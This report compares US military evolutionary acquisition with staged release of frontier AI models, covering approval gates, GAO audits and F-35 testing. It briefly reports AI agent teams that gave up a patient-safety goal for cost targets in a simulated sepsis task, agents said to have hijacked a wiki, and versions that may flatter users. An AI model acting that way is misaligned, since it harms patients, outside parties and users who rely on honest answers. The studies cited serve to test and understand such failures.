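# Evolutionary acquisition as a model for staged release of frontier AI that changes after approval

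## Evolutionary acquisition, staged AI release and the problem of change after approval

Evolutionary acquisition is the practice of buying and fielding a military system in successive usable versions instead of waiting for one complete version. The United States Department of Defense has preferred it, at least on paper, since the start of this century. Developers of advanced AI models do something that looks similar when they release a new model to a few users first and to many later, changing it throughout. Both practices have the same problem. An official or a safety team tests and approves one version, but the people who rely on that approval are soon using a different one.

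Correcting a spelling in a menu after approval does not affect the evidence behind the approval, but retraining the model may invalidate nearly all of it. This report compares evolutionary acquisition with staged AI release because military buyers have spent more than two decades approving systems in versions.

### From one finished system to a series of versions

Under the older method, "single step to full capability", the US Department of Defense fixed a performance requirement and worked until it had a design that would meet all of it on first deployment. This usually took more than ten years for an aircraft or a ship, according to Pagliano and O'Rourke's (2006) Congressional Research Service briefing, *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs*. Under evolutionary acquisition, the department quickly develops a first version that meets part of the requirement (50%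 to 60% in the briefing's illustration). Troops use it, and what they learn shapes later versions until one meets the whole requirement.

The case for evolutionary acquisition rested on how long conventional programs took to deliver. *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001) reports on a workshop where two speakers showed the same chart, in which the average time from the start of a program to the first usable delivery to troops was approaching a decade. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, blamed programs that aimed for a big leap before the technology was ready, then spent years in development while it matured (*Defense Acquisitions*, 2003). An evolutionary program puts only what already works into the first version, so users get a less capable system sooner.

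Pagliano and O'Rourke warned that, under this approach, Congress might have to approve a program's start without a firm design, quantity, cost or schedule, and might have no original benchmark to hold the program to years later. Supporters answered that the old long-range figures had given only an illusion of knowledge, and that figures for the next few years would be more reliable. Both points can be true, because the approver knows more about the next version but has agreed to much less about the final one.

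### Increments and spirals

An increment is one version or stage, which the department approves and puts into use before it has finished the next. Section 802 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003 defines it as one of the "discrete phases or blocks" of a program, each running from planned definition through development to the fielding of something operationally useful. The contracting website Wifcon reproduces the section on its page *Report to Congress on Evolutionary Acquisition of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*.

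Spiral development happens inside an increment. Developers, testers and users go through repeated cycles of building, trying and correcting, without fixing the final requirement at the start. Hansen and colleagues explained that a block ends in fielding but a single spiral normally does not. A program might therefore run five spirals and field only the result of the fifth.

People confused the two terms from the beginning. Pete Aldridge, then the department's chief buyer, issued a memo on April 12, 2002 because, as Inside Defense reported, there had been "some confusion" about what spiral development meant. The Senate Armed Services Committee said that incremental acquisition and spiral development were "not interchangeable". Congress then added to the confusion by defining "spiral" differently in law, as a phase of a research program that results in prototypes fit for fielding. In the department's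 usage, the cycles take place within an increment, and it is the increment that needs approval for use.

Under the new instruction, programs could either define the full capability in advance and assign requirements to every block, or define the first block firmly and leave requirements for later blocks unassigned. AI developers are mostly in the second position, since a company launching a model can rarely specify what next year's version will be able to do.

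### The policy from 2000 to 2026

A 2000 revision of the department's acquisition directives was the first to name evolutionary acquisition as the preferred approach, according to the National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010). Pagliano and O'Rourke date the adoption to 2001, when the department announced that it would use the approach for ballistic missile defense and a new family of Navy ships.

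Congress accepted evolutionary acquisition but attached conditions in the act of December 2002. Section 802 gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to report how the department would apply its existing rules to each increment of a major program, including the first. The report had to cover how officials would approve requirements, set cost and schedule goals, and carry out operational testing, which means testing by typical users under realistic conditions.

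Section 803 was stricter. Its text, in Wifcon's *Spiral Development Under Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, barred any major research and development program from using spiral development without a plan that the Secretary or one of a few senior officials had approved. The plan had to contain:

- a reason for dividing the program into spirals, and overall goals for cost, schedule and performance
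- measurable exit criteria for the first spiral, with a testing plan to show that the program had met them
- a cap on the number of prototypes, and further criteria to meet before production could exceed it

Congress also asked for independent validation of the exit criteria and for yearly status reports from 2003 to 2008. These are early readiness gates, where a program must show evidence before it moves on.

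The department answered with a report in April 2003 and a new policy in May. Each increment now needed its own decision to begin development, its own baseline of cost and schedule goals, and an independent operational assessment before release to users. GAO judged the response adequate on the whole, but it noticed that the policy had dropped the word "measurable" from the exit criteria and found it unclear who would validate those criteria independently. The department replied that the milestone decision authority, the official who approves a program's passage from one phase to the next, provided the independent check, but that official is only weakly independent.

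The conditions also had no immediate practical effect. The department's draft report to Congress listed no approved spiral development programs as of September 30, 2003. Space systems and missile defense, the best-known evolutionary program, ran under separate guidance and together received about 35% of that year's development funds.

Evolutionary acquisition had a different weakness when applied to software. By 2010 the National Research Council had found that every evolutionary cycle repeated all the program phases and milestones, with four or possibly five formal decision reviews. Managers could still deliver software in short cycles under these rules, but the council thought this took "heroics". Many large programs squeezed the old sequence of specify, build and test into each increment. Requiring full approval for every version protects the approver, but it defeats the purpose of evolutionary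 acquisition by making new versions infrequent.

In January 2020 the Department of Defense replaced its single main structure with the Adaptive Acquisition Framework. *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), as amended in 2022, set out six pathways: urgent needs, rapid prototyping and fielding, major systems, software, business systems and services. The instruction remains in force with a further amendment of April 8, 2026, listed as Change 2 in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

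The software pathway matters most for AI. It has a planning phase and an execution phase. During execution, a team builds a minimum viable product for users to try, then a first release fit for operations, and then keeps developing the software. The diagram of the process from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, includes the words "Software is never done." Under the rules in DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a program must show that its capability works for operational use within a year of first committing development funds, and must deliver new capability at least once a year after that. Whatever its cost, it does not count as a major defense acquisition program, the category that sections 802 and 803 addressed. *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* (Albon, 2025) reported that in March 2025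 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department's components to use this pathway.

### What can change in a released AI system

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Most people use one through a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, filters, tools, routing and an interface. Staged release means expanding such a system's users, uses or permissions in steps. After any step, the developer can change the system at three layers.

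The innermost layer is the model itself, a very large set of numbers called weights that are set during training. A developer can train the model further or put a different set of weights behind the same product name. A developer can also compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, a change that is easier to overlook. The compressed copy is cheaper to run and may answer nearly every ordinary question as the original did, but respond differently to the rare questions that a safety test covered.

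The rest of the system consists of instructions, filters, tools and routing. Instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, and adding one sentence to them can change behavior in every conversation without changing the model's weights. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Tools let the model act, for example by searching the web or running code. Routing determines which of several models handles a request, so two people who ask the same product the same question may get answers from different models.

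The outermost layer is the interface people use to reach the system. Suppose a company tests its model as a chatbot and later sells it through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software call the model directly. Those firms write their own instructions and attach their own tools, and they may not get all of the chatbot's filters. The chatbot's test results are then evidence about a different system from the one those firms deploy, even if the weights are identical.

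Even if nobody changes a model, its performance can also decline through drift, when real-world conditions move away from the data on which the developer trained and tested it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the software pathway provides for drift. They took a hypothetical AI program and a conventional software program through the planning phase and checked at each step whether official guidance specified what the program office should do. The guidance was consistent on modular delivery and general cybersecurity. It was weak or absent on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and managing drift, and supplementary documents closed only some of the gaps. Because the study examined only documents, it doesn't show what program offices do in practice.

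A later Department of War instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8, covers AI both as a tool for writing software and as part of what the department fields. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that components must verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI-enabled capability and monitor them continuously in operation. Teams must also record the models and versions they use to generate or test software. Monitoring can reveal that a system has changed, but whether the change calls for recertification (a renewed decision that the system may stay in use) is a separate question.

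### Adding capability and adding access

A military increment usually adds capability, while an AI release stage usually adds access, and this difference limits almost every lesson drawn from comparing weapons with AI models. If the first block of a missile lacks a sensor that engineers have not finished, the missile cannot use that sensor whatever happens in the field. An AI model, however, is already trained when the first outsider uses it, and a hundred chosen testers may be using the same model that millions of people will use later. At the early stage, only a list of permitted users, a filter or a withheld permission restricts it, and any of these can fail.

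Early use of an AI model provides more relevant evidence about later use than experience with a first block does in evolutionary acquisition, because later users will get the same model, while later blocks will include parts that do not exist yet. But early users are few and seldom typical. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first ten thousand. Larger groups of users also behave differently. They teach one another how to get around a filter, and when the developer patches it, they try something else. In that respect, a model and its users form a complex adaptive system, in which the parts adjust to one another so that nobody can infer the behavior of the whole from the parts.

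The reasons for going in stages also differ. The National Research Council distinguished evolutionary acquisition, which postpones work because some technology is immature, from iterative software development, where the technology is ready but nobody can write down the requirements until users have tried the system. Accordingly, a weapon increment takes up to five years and a software increment less than 18 months. Staged AI release is closer to the software case, because its early stages serve mainly to find out what people will do with a capability that already exists.

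Military thinking includes a version of staged access. At the workshop that Hansen and colleagues described, Michael Bloom of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, illustrated it with a farmer moving a herd of cows between two hilltop fields, who tests a new bridge by sending one cow across while the others take the old trail through the valley. Bloom wanted tests to establish a "flight envelope", the range of conditions in which a new system may operate, and to widen it as the system matured. His scheme limits exposure to a system that is already built, and it is probably the idea in the evolutionary acquisition literature that applies most directly to AI.

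In practice, developers can combine the two kinds of step. A developer might open a chatbot to a thousand testers, then to all subscribers, and then let it run code on subscribers' computers. Before the third step, the developer might also replace the weights with an improved set. The third step would look like another widening of access, but the subscribers' months of experience would have been with the old weights and without permission to run code.

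## Deciding whether a complex adaptive system should be fielded before it is fully understood

Usually a buyer tests a system, learns how it behaves and then decides whether to field it. In the early 2000s several researchers who advised the US military argued that this order fails for some systems, because nobody can learn enough about them until people use them. Their main example was an Air Force command center.

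### The Air and Space Operations Center

An Air and Space Operations Center (AOC) is where a US air commander's staff plan and direct air operations across a theater of war. In *Engineering Complex Systems*, Norman and Kuras counted more than 80 elements in the AOC, including servers, databases, communications equipment and applications. About 30 separately funded programs could change parts of it independently. In *Complex systems and evolutionary engineering*, Kuras and Bar-Yam (2003) observed that the centers evolved continually and no two were exactly alike.

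Such a center has the main properties of a complex adaptive system. Its parts are interdependent, so a change in one alters how others work. They also adapt to one another. For example, when other organizations brought in an application called ADOCS, the managers of the existing TBMCS software added services so that the two could work together. The system as a whole behaves unpredictably, a property called emergence. It also shows path dependence, meaning that earlier choices restrict later ones. Software that joins two systems around one way of working, for instance, makes it harder to adopt another.

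The AOC fits this description unevenly. Norman and Kuras gave it only a "marginal pass" on emergence, because the Air Force knew reasonably well how it wanted a center to behave. They thought the wider command organization around it fit better. The marginal pass weakens the AOC as an example, because emergence would do more than any other property to make advance testing unreliable.

The Air Force tried to stop the variation. General John Jumper declared the centers to be weapon systems, and the service made one center's configuration the official baseline, with formal control over changes. Norman's *Engineering a Complex System* calls the effect a "speed-bump". Staff went on adding systems almost as before, for reasons that made sense to the people fighting the war. Commanders used their own funds for local fixes, and the center for the Iraq war was built with such money. Freezing the definition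 of the center also didn't stop the owners of its component systems from changing them. A company that builds a product on another company's AI model is in a similar position, because the other company can change the model.

### The argument for competing variants

*Large scale engineering and evolutionary change* (Bar-Yam, 2002) uses the Advanced Automation System as a case study. The U.S. government began this project to modernize air traffic control in 1982 and abandoned it in 1994, after spending $3 billion to $6 billion. Bar-Yam thought that conventional engineering had reached its limits, and began the argument for this with testing.

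If each of the AOC's 80 elements existed in only two versions, there would be 2<sup>80</sup> possible configurations, or about a million billion billion, even without counting different missions and users. No program of advance tests could cover them all. Norman and Kuras added that money and staff for large tests are scarce, and that larger tests are more likely to turn up an incompatibility that nobody knows how to resolve.

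Engineers usually avoid this problem by dividing a system into parts, testing each part and then assembling them. That works if the parts have little effect on one another, but 80 elements form 3,160 pairs, and any pair may interact. Bar-Yam (2005) argued in *About engineering complex systems* that the interdependence of the parts, and the communication it requires between design teams, limits what planning can achieve. Norman and Kuras listed four conditions for traditional systems engineering, none of which the AOC met: a clear outcome known in advance, a single manager who controls resources, centrally managed change, and money and staff that the manager can reassign.

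If planners can neither test the whole system nor rely on tested parts, they can still choose between alternatives by comparing them in use. Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, proposed keeping conventional engineering for projects that are not too complex. For more complex ones, several groups would design variants and test them against one another in the field. A new variant enters one part of the system while older versions keep working elsewhere. If users find it better, they adopt it, and the older versions handle less and less of the work. In air traffic control, for instance, one controller could use a new display while a second, at a conventional station, could override.

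Under the Department of Defense's evolutionary acquisition, each increment extends or replaces the one before, and there is usually no rival design in service that might prove better.

The fact that nobody can test every configuration is also a weaker argument for fielding than it looks, because a well-chosen sample of tests can still reveal a great deal. Field use, too, covers only a tiny fraction of those million billion billion configurations. It is more realistic than testing, but that advantage is worth having only if variants run in parallel, failures stay local and survivable, feedback identifies the better variant, and somebody can withdraw the worse one.

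### How well frontier AI fits the assumptions

A frontier model with fixed weights does not adapt. Its behavior is hard to predict from its weights, but a developer can copy it exactly and repeat tests on the copy, which nobody could do with an AOC. The deployed system, however, adapts through its users, through other companies that adjust the tools they connect to it, and through other AI agents (programs that use a model to act toward a goal) that respond to its actions.

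According to a paper from Sandia, an American national laboratory, engineers overlook such adaptation by narrowing their "aperture of concern" to a few functions and environments over a limited time. A safety test of the model alone is narrow in the same way. The case against relying on advance tests is therefore weak for the fixed model but much stronger for the deployed system.

Developers can run variants in parallel by sending some users to a new version while the rest stay on the old one, but most users of a product get copies of the same model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that when many applications depend on one model, their failures may be correlated, and an attack that works on one may work on others. Copies can also make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026),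 people and AI agents chose routes after receiving the same warning. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The researchers attributed the agents' persistent avoidance of the better road to similar models reacting to shared information.

Small differences between agents can reduce wasted capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services. The researchers gave every agent in some groups the same number and gave each agent in other groups a different one, using the same overall set of numbers in both cases. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but the groups with mixed numbers wasted less capacity, a difference that testing one agent at a time would have missed.

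Failures are harder to contain with AI than with a radar display, because an agent with internet access can affect people who never joined the trial. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, which became public only in September. Limiting the number of users through a staged release may therefore not limit the number of people affected.

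Feedback works well for faults that users notice at once, such as slow answers, but less well for rare harms. Suppose one version fails dangerously once in a million conversations and another fails twice. After a million conversations with each, the developer expects one failure against two, and chance could easily produce that difference. After 20 million with each, it expects 20 against 40 and can probably tell the versions apart, but by then users have suffered about 60 failures, and the comparison still assumes that somebody recognizes and reports every one. A developer that simply keeps the version users like better may also be choosing the one that flatters them more.

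A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a new version by restoring the previous one, but it cannot recall weights that outsiders have downloaded or undo what an agent has already done.

### Behavior that appears only in groups of agents

Two studies from late 2026 measured how misleading tests of a single agent can be. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times.

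In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

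The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

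In the sepsis task, agents in a team tended to keep to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Together these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, though the link was weaker in the recommender task. Another Claude model labeled the behaviors after being told how each run had ended, which may have biased the labels. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help.

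Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for a shared resource. They compared teams in which each agent acted for a different person with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The table shows results for teams whose agents could message one another.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
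|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for releasing code: share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, teams honored one user's particular request about half as often as the coordinator did.

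As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop, but anyone who had tested only teams of four would have had little warning of it.

Remedies did not carry over from one setting to another. Adding a lead agent improved the use of the computing budget. Among the personal assistants, letting only a lead complete the order did about as well as rerunning the failed attempt. A software check that made an agent read its waiting messages before committing helped more, rescuing 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, against 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, well above the coordinator.

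Both studies suggest that testing the parts of a system can mislead about the whole. They are also evidence that advance testing can be useful, because the researchers found these failures in simulations, before any hospital or clinic depended on the agents. Such tests are expensive. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most outside researchers may be unable to afford that, but the expense is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

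### The cost of deferring work to later increments

Fielding in increments can be expensive even if nothing dangerous happens. In *From Amorphous to Defined*, Dillard and Ford (2007) simulated a weapons project as a flow of work through five phases, from requirements to user testing, with limited numbers of developers and managers. They calibrated the simulation on the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that the Army had developed in a single step. They adjusted the project so that it would eventually satisfy 91% of its requirements, and ran it once as a single step and once with the work split evenly into three overlapping blocks.

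| Simulated result | Single step | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement satisfied | week 470 | week 397 |
| Last achievable requirement satisfied | week 518 | week 762 |
| Development cost | $719 million | $1,555 million |
| Requirements satisfied by week 518 | 91% | 18% |

Users received part of the system 73 weeks sooner but waited 244 weeks longer for the rest, at more than twice the cost. Each block repeated the start-up work, contracting and reviews, and the blocks competed for the same managers.

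Dillard and Ford treated these figures as relative values, not predictions. The simulation also leaves out the main benefit of fielding early. Its list of requirements is fixed, so early users cannot show that some of them were unnecessary. The 18% figure depends partly on the choice of deadline, because a project built in blocks delivers in jumps and looks poor if the deadline falls just before a jump.

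The two historical cases do not settle the matter either. The Army Tactical Missile System, developed in increments from mature technology, arrived on budget and on schedule. The Javelin began with immature technology and overran, so the technology's maturity may matter more than the number of steps. But a later production change to the Army Tactical Missile System caused a missile to fail and led to a costly refit of those already built.

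Little of the simulated cost carries over to AI, because widening access to a finished model defers no development work. Dillard and Ford's *Too Little Too Soon?* (2007) lists traits that suit a product to incremental release: it is easy to change, costs almost nothing to reproduce and can meet its requirements by degrees. Software is easy to change and copy, and a model's next version can answer somewhat faster, but some safety requirements, such as not helping a novice build a biological weapon, are much closer to pass or fail.

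A developer that releases a model now and plans to finish its safeguards later is deferring pass-or-fail work. In the military debate over evolutionary acquisition, users feared they would never receive the later increments, and testers feared several configurations would reach the field without comprehensive tests. Promised safeguards carry the same risks, and competition gives a developer a reason to spend its time on the next model instead.

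### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning from use means accepting some mistakes, and some are too serious to risk. Dillard and Ford thought that products with lethal hazards for their users might be poor candidates for spiral development, and believed that this was why space officials declined to use it for NASA's planned Crew Exploration Vehicle. But they also pointed out that soldiers facing roadside bombs die while engineers perfect a defense, so even a crude early version may save lives. A hospital waiting for a better diagnostic model may be in the soldiers' position, while a company deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to NASA's.

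Running more variants raises the risk of a rare catastrophe. If each of ten variants independently has a 1% chance of causing one during its trial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If a thousand independent uses pass without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

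Kolt and colleagues start from much the same theory as Bar-Yam but give nearly opposite advice. They argue that because harm can spread quickly through connected systems, regulators must be able to intervene early and on a large scale, before anyone fully understands the danger. The case for strong measures may even weaken as knowledge improves, just as closing borders achieves less once a disease has spread. They also want rules that change with new evidence, but note that existing AI frameworks do not specify what information should prompt a change.

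The disagreement is about whether a failure stays local. The air traffic controller with the new display has a colleague at the next station who can override. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, describe an automated trading tool so widely used that one flaw could do large-scale economic harm. They consider AI in closed or weakly connected settings less dangerous, so their position does not rule out early fielding there.

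It is unclear how much such decisions should rely on complexity theory. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI governance should draw on experience with ecosystems, economies and public health, but acknowledges that the lessons transfer imperfectly. The Sandia paper judged that the science was still young and had too little contact with real systems. The theory is more useful for explaining why forecasts fail than for helping an official decide how much risk to accept.

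Early fielding is easiest to defend when a proven fallback runs alongside the new version and a failure cannot spread before someone notices it. A coding agent may meet both conditions if a person reviews every change before it takes effect and the old code stays in service. The same model would probably meet neither if it directly controlled a power grid, and a successful trial as a coding agent would be little reason to give it that control.

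## Setting the increments and the evidence needed to move to the next

Anyone who fields a system in stages has to decide how much goes into each stage and what the program must show before the next one starts. The Department of Defense's 2003 weapons policy covered both in one rule, which GAO quoted that November. A program could leave technology development once it had identified an affordable piece of militarily useful capability, demonstrated the technology for it in a relevant environment, and shown that it could develop the piece for production quickly, normally in under five years. Anything that was not ready waited for a later increment.

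The Navy sized an increment this way for the MK 54 MOD 2 torpedo. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023), the program put off high-altitude and vertical launch to deliver a basic version sooner.

Such a rule is harder to keep once a program is under way. A manager who is behind schedule can usually find a reason to start the next stage now and collect the missing evidence later. Most of the lessons AI developers can draw from the military experience therefore concern the gates between stages.

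### The three knowledge points

GAO, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, took its model of a gate from successful commercial companies. It identified three "knowledge points", each of which a program should reach before committing more money:

- Before the program starts, the developer's technology, engineering knowledge, time and money match what the customer needs.
- Before initial manufacturing, the design is stable and performs as expected.
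- Before production, the developer can make the product within its cost, schedule and quality targets, and has shown that it is reliable.

The order matters because gaps in knowledge at one point carry over to the next. If a program starts with a radar that works only in a laboratory, engineers will probably have to change the radar's size or power supply later. They then have to redraw the parts around it, and the factory has to replace any tools it already bought for the old drawings.

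A knowledge point restrains a program only if it has what GAO calls a control, a measurable criterion that the decision maker must consider before letting the program advance. In 2003 GAO compared the department's new policy with commercial practice and found its controls incomplete at all three knowledge points.

The gap was smallest at the start. The policy directed programs to validate their main requirements and have a technical solution, but it did not emphasize the systems engineering needed to check that the solution matched the requirements. For the design, the department listed sensible measures, such as the share of drawings completed and the number of design reviews held, but required none of them. GAO's benchmark was 90% of the drawings completed. For production, the policy called for "no significant manufacturing risks" at the start of low-rate production, without defining a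 significant risk. Programs did not have to show that their manufacturing processes were under control until full-rate production, and even then the policy set no measure. Low-rate production can last for years, so a factory could build many weapons before the program had to provide that evidence.

The department replied that its framework already contained the controls it needed. Leaving room for judgment has some merit. A team that must finish 90% of its drawings can meet the target with drawings it expects to throw away, and the figure is little use for judging a product that is mostly software. But if a gate has no number, nobody can later show that a program failed to meet it.

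### How often programs meet them

In April 2006 GAO reported on 23 major programs that had started development under the revised policy between October 2000 and December 2004. It found that nearly 80% "did not fully follow the knowledge-based process" for building a business case. Officials had allowed those programs to skip the first major decision review and the systems engineering that went with it. Almost three-fourths of the 23 programs had begun development with immature critical technologies. Of the programs that had reached a design review, half held it before their designs were mature.

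Ten of the 23 programs already expected development costs to grow by more than 30% or their first delivery to slip by at least a year. Together they had added $23 billion to their estimates. Most of the others were at an early stage, so the final count may well have been higher.

Later audits found a similar pattern. In 2017 GAO found that only one of the four programs that had recently entered development met all the criteria that applied to it. The most recent figures for this measure are in the 2023 assessment, which counted how many programs had completed each of seven practices in time for the decision that practice was meant to inform.

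| Knowledge point | Practice | Programs that completed it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of development | Critical technologies nearly in final form, demonstrated in a relevant environment | 20 of 31 |
| Start of development | Critical technologies in final form, demonstrated in a realistic environment | 3 of 28 |
| Start of development | Preliminary design review of the whole system | 22 of 35 |
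| Design | At least 90% of drawings released | 8 of 26 |
| Design | Integrated prototype of the whole system tested | 5 of 23 |
| Production | Critical processes demonstrated on a pilot production line | 11 of 13 |
| Production | Production-representative prototype tested in its intended environment | 6 of 15 |

In these counts, the share of programs that passed a gate depended heavily on its wording. About two-thirds of programs had technologies that were nearly finished and worked in a relevant environment, but about one in nine had finished technologies that worked in a realistic environment. Programs also did much better at showing that a factory could make the product than at showing that the product worked where people would use it. The counts can't be combined into a single update of the 80% figure, because GAO included a program in a row only if it had passed that milestone and the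 practice applied to it.

GAO gave three examples of programs that went ahead without such evidence. The Navy's Infrared Search and Track sensor program completed its critical design review in 2012 without testing an integrated prototype, and began production in 2015. In 2022 the Navy delayed the sensor's operational date by three years, after 20% to 30% of the manufactured components failed to meet specifications. The T-7A training jet entered development in 2018 without a preliminary design review, and tests in 2022 showed that its ejection system was not airworthy. The new presidential aircraft program held its critical design review before engineers had released 90% of the drawings, and fell more than two years behind schedule.

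GAO picked these cases because they had gone wrong, which limits what they prove. A preliminary review might not have caught the fault in the ejection system, and part of the delay to the presidential aircraft came from a shortage of workers. Programs with mature technology may also do better because they are attempting something easier. Still, a fault costs less to correct in a drawing than in a finished aircraft, so anyone who wants to skip the review should have to justify skipping it.

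From 2024, GAO assessed programs mainly against a different set of practices, drawn from companies that develop products in repeated cycles, so its latest numbers are not directly comparable with earlier ones. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that had entered the department's rapid prototyping and fielding pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO generally counted a technology as mature at level 7 on a nine-level readiness scale, but some of these programs started with technologies at level 3 or 4. Eleven other programs had not identified their critical technologies when they began. One of them, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, identified its critical technologies seven years after joining the pathway, and several were immature.

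The pathway is meant to let programs finish within five years. The F-15EX fighter entered it with mature technology and reached full-rate production in that time. The program to re-engine the B-52 bomber now expects to deliver its first usable capability 14 years after entering the pathway. Under the department's policy, the pathway is for capabilities mature enough to field within five years, but the policy does not clearly require mature technology at entry. GAO recommended such a requirement, and the department agreed.

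The 2026 assessment also complicates the case for gates. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, and GAO blames a linear approach in which programs fix their requirements early and then work through a series of milestones. Stricter gates would make that process safer but wouldn't speed it up. GAO would rather have programs build a minimum viable product, the smallest version users would find worth having, and improve it in cycles. Only 16 of the 48 programs it reviewed had done this fully or planned to. A gate is easier to enforce on a small increment because the program has less to prove and loses less if the increment is rejected.

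### The F-35

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when production does not wait for evidence, though it only partly fits the model of evolutionary acquisition. In 2006 GAO criticized the program for attempting a major leap in capability in a single development effort, the opposite of what the policy calls for. But the government bought the aircraft in successive lots while development continued, and later upgrades were meant to come in increments.

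Production began in 2006. Testing whether the aircraft could survive modern air defenses required scenarios that were too dangerous or expensive to fly on an open range, so the program set out to build a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) describes how the program underestimated the task, abandoned its first design and started again. The second version worked, and Schmidt and Guertin call it a "gold standard" for validated simulation, but it became operational only after more than 1,000 aircraft had been built. Engineers could still fix the problems that the tests revealed, but at a higher cost than if they had found them earlier. Schmidt and Guertin have each headed the Pentagon's independent test office, so they have reason to value such testing, but the order of events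 is undisputed.

The program completed its simulator trials and its initial operational testing in September 2023. The independent test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), reported the results in February 2024, and the department approved full-rate production in March. By then a bad result could have led to repairs and perhaps smaller orders, but not to a different aircraft, so the approval no longer served much of the purpose of a production gate.

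The program is now upgrading the F-35 through Block 4, much of which depends on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new computers, memory and cockpit displays. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), Block 4 is more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate. The department expects to finish it in 2031, at least five years late and with fewer capabilities than it first planned. TR-3 is three years late.

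Software for the F-35's older TR-2 computers comes in numbered versions, each a small increment, and the program planned a few rounds of building and testing for each. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), compares those plans with what happened.

| Software version | Rounds planned | Rounds needed | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
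| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022, with less than the planned capability |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | March 2023 | not released by the end of September 2025 |

In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because the software was unstable and had critical deficiencies. They resumed limited testing that October but didn't begin full operational testing until September 2025. In fiscal year 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on the version, six in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which suggested to DOT&E that the developers had not retested them adequately. The program fielded no new combat capability that fiscal year.

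The history of 30R08 is embarrassing, but in one respect it shows a gate working. The software did not meet the testers' standard, and the program kept it out of operational squadrons. The program handled the newer TR-3 aircraft differently. Their software was so unstable that the program first put finished jets into storage. It then switched off some combat functions in the TR-3 software that the older TR-2 aircraft already had, and the program office, the military services and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed to accept deliveries with this cut-down version.

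By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, and DOT&E reported that none of those delivered to the American services was capable of combat. The program had developed two versions of TR-3 software for the field, 40R01 and 40R02, but the program office considered neither suitable for operational testing. A year earlier, DOT&E had warned that the program had not adequately planned to complete such testing before delivering the aircraft. Defense One (2025) reported that DOT&E expected dedicated tests in mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after deliveries began.

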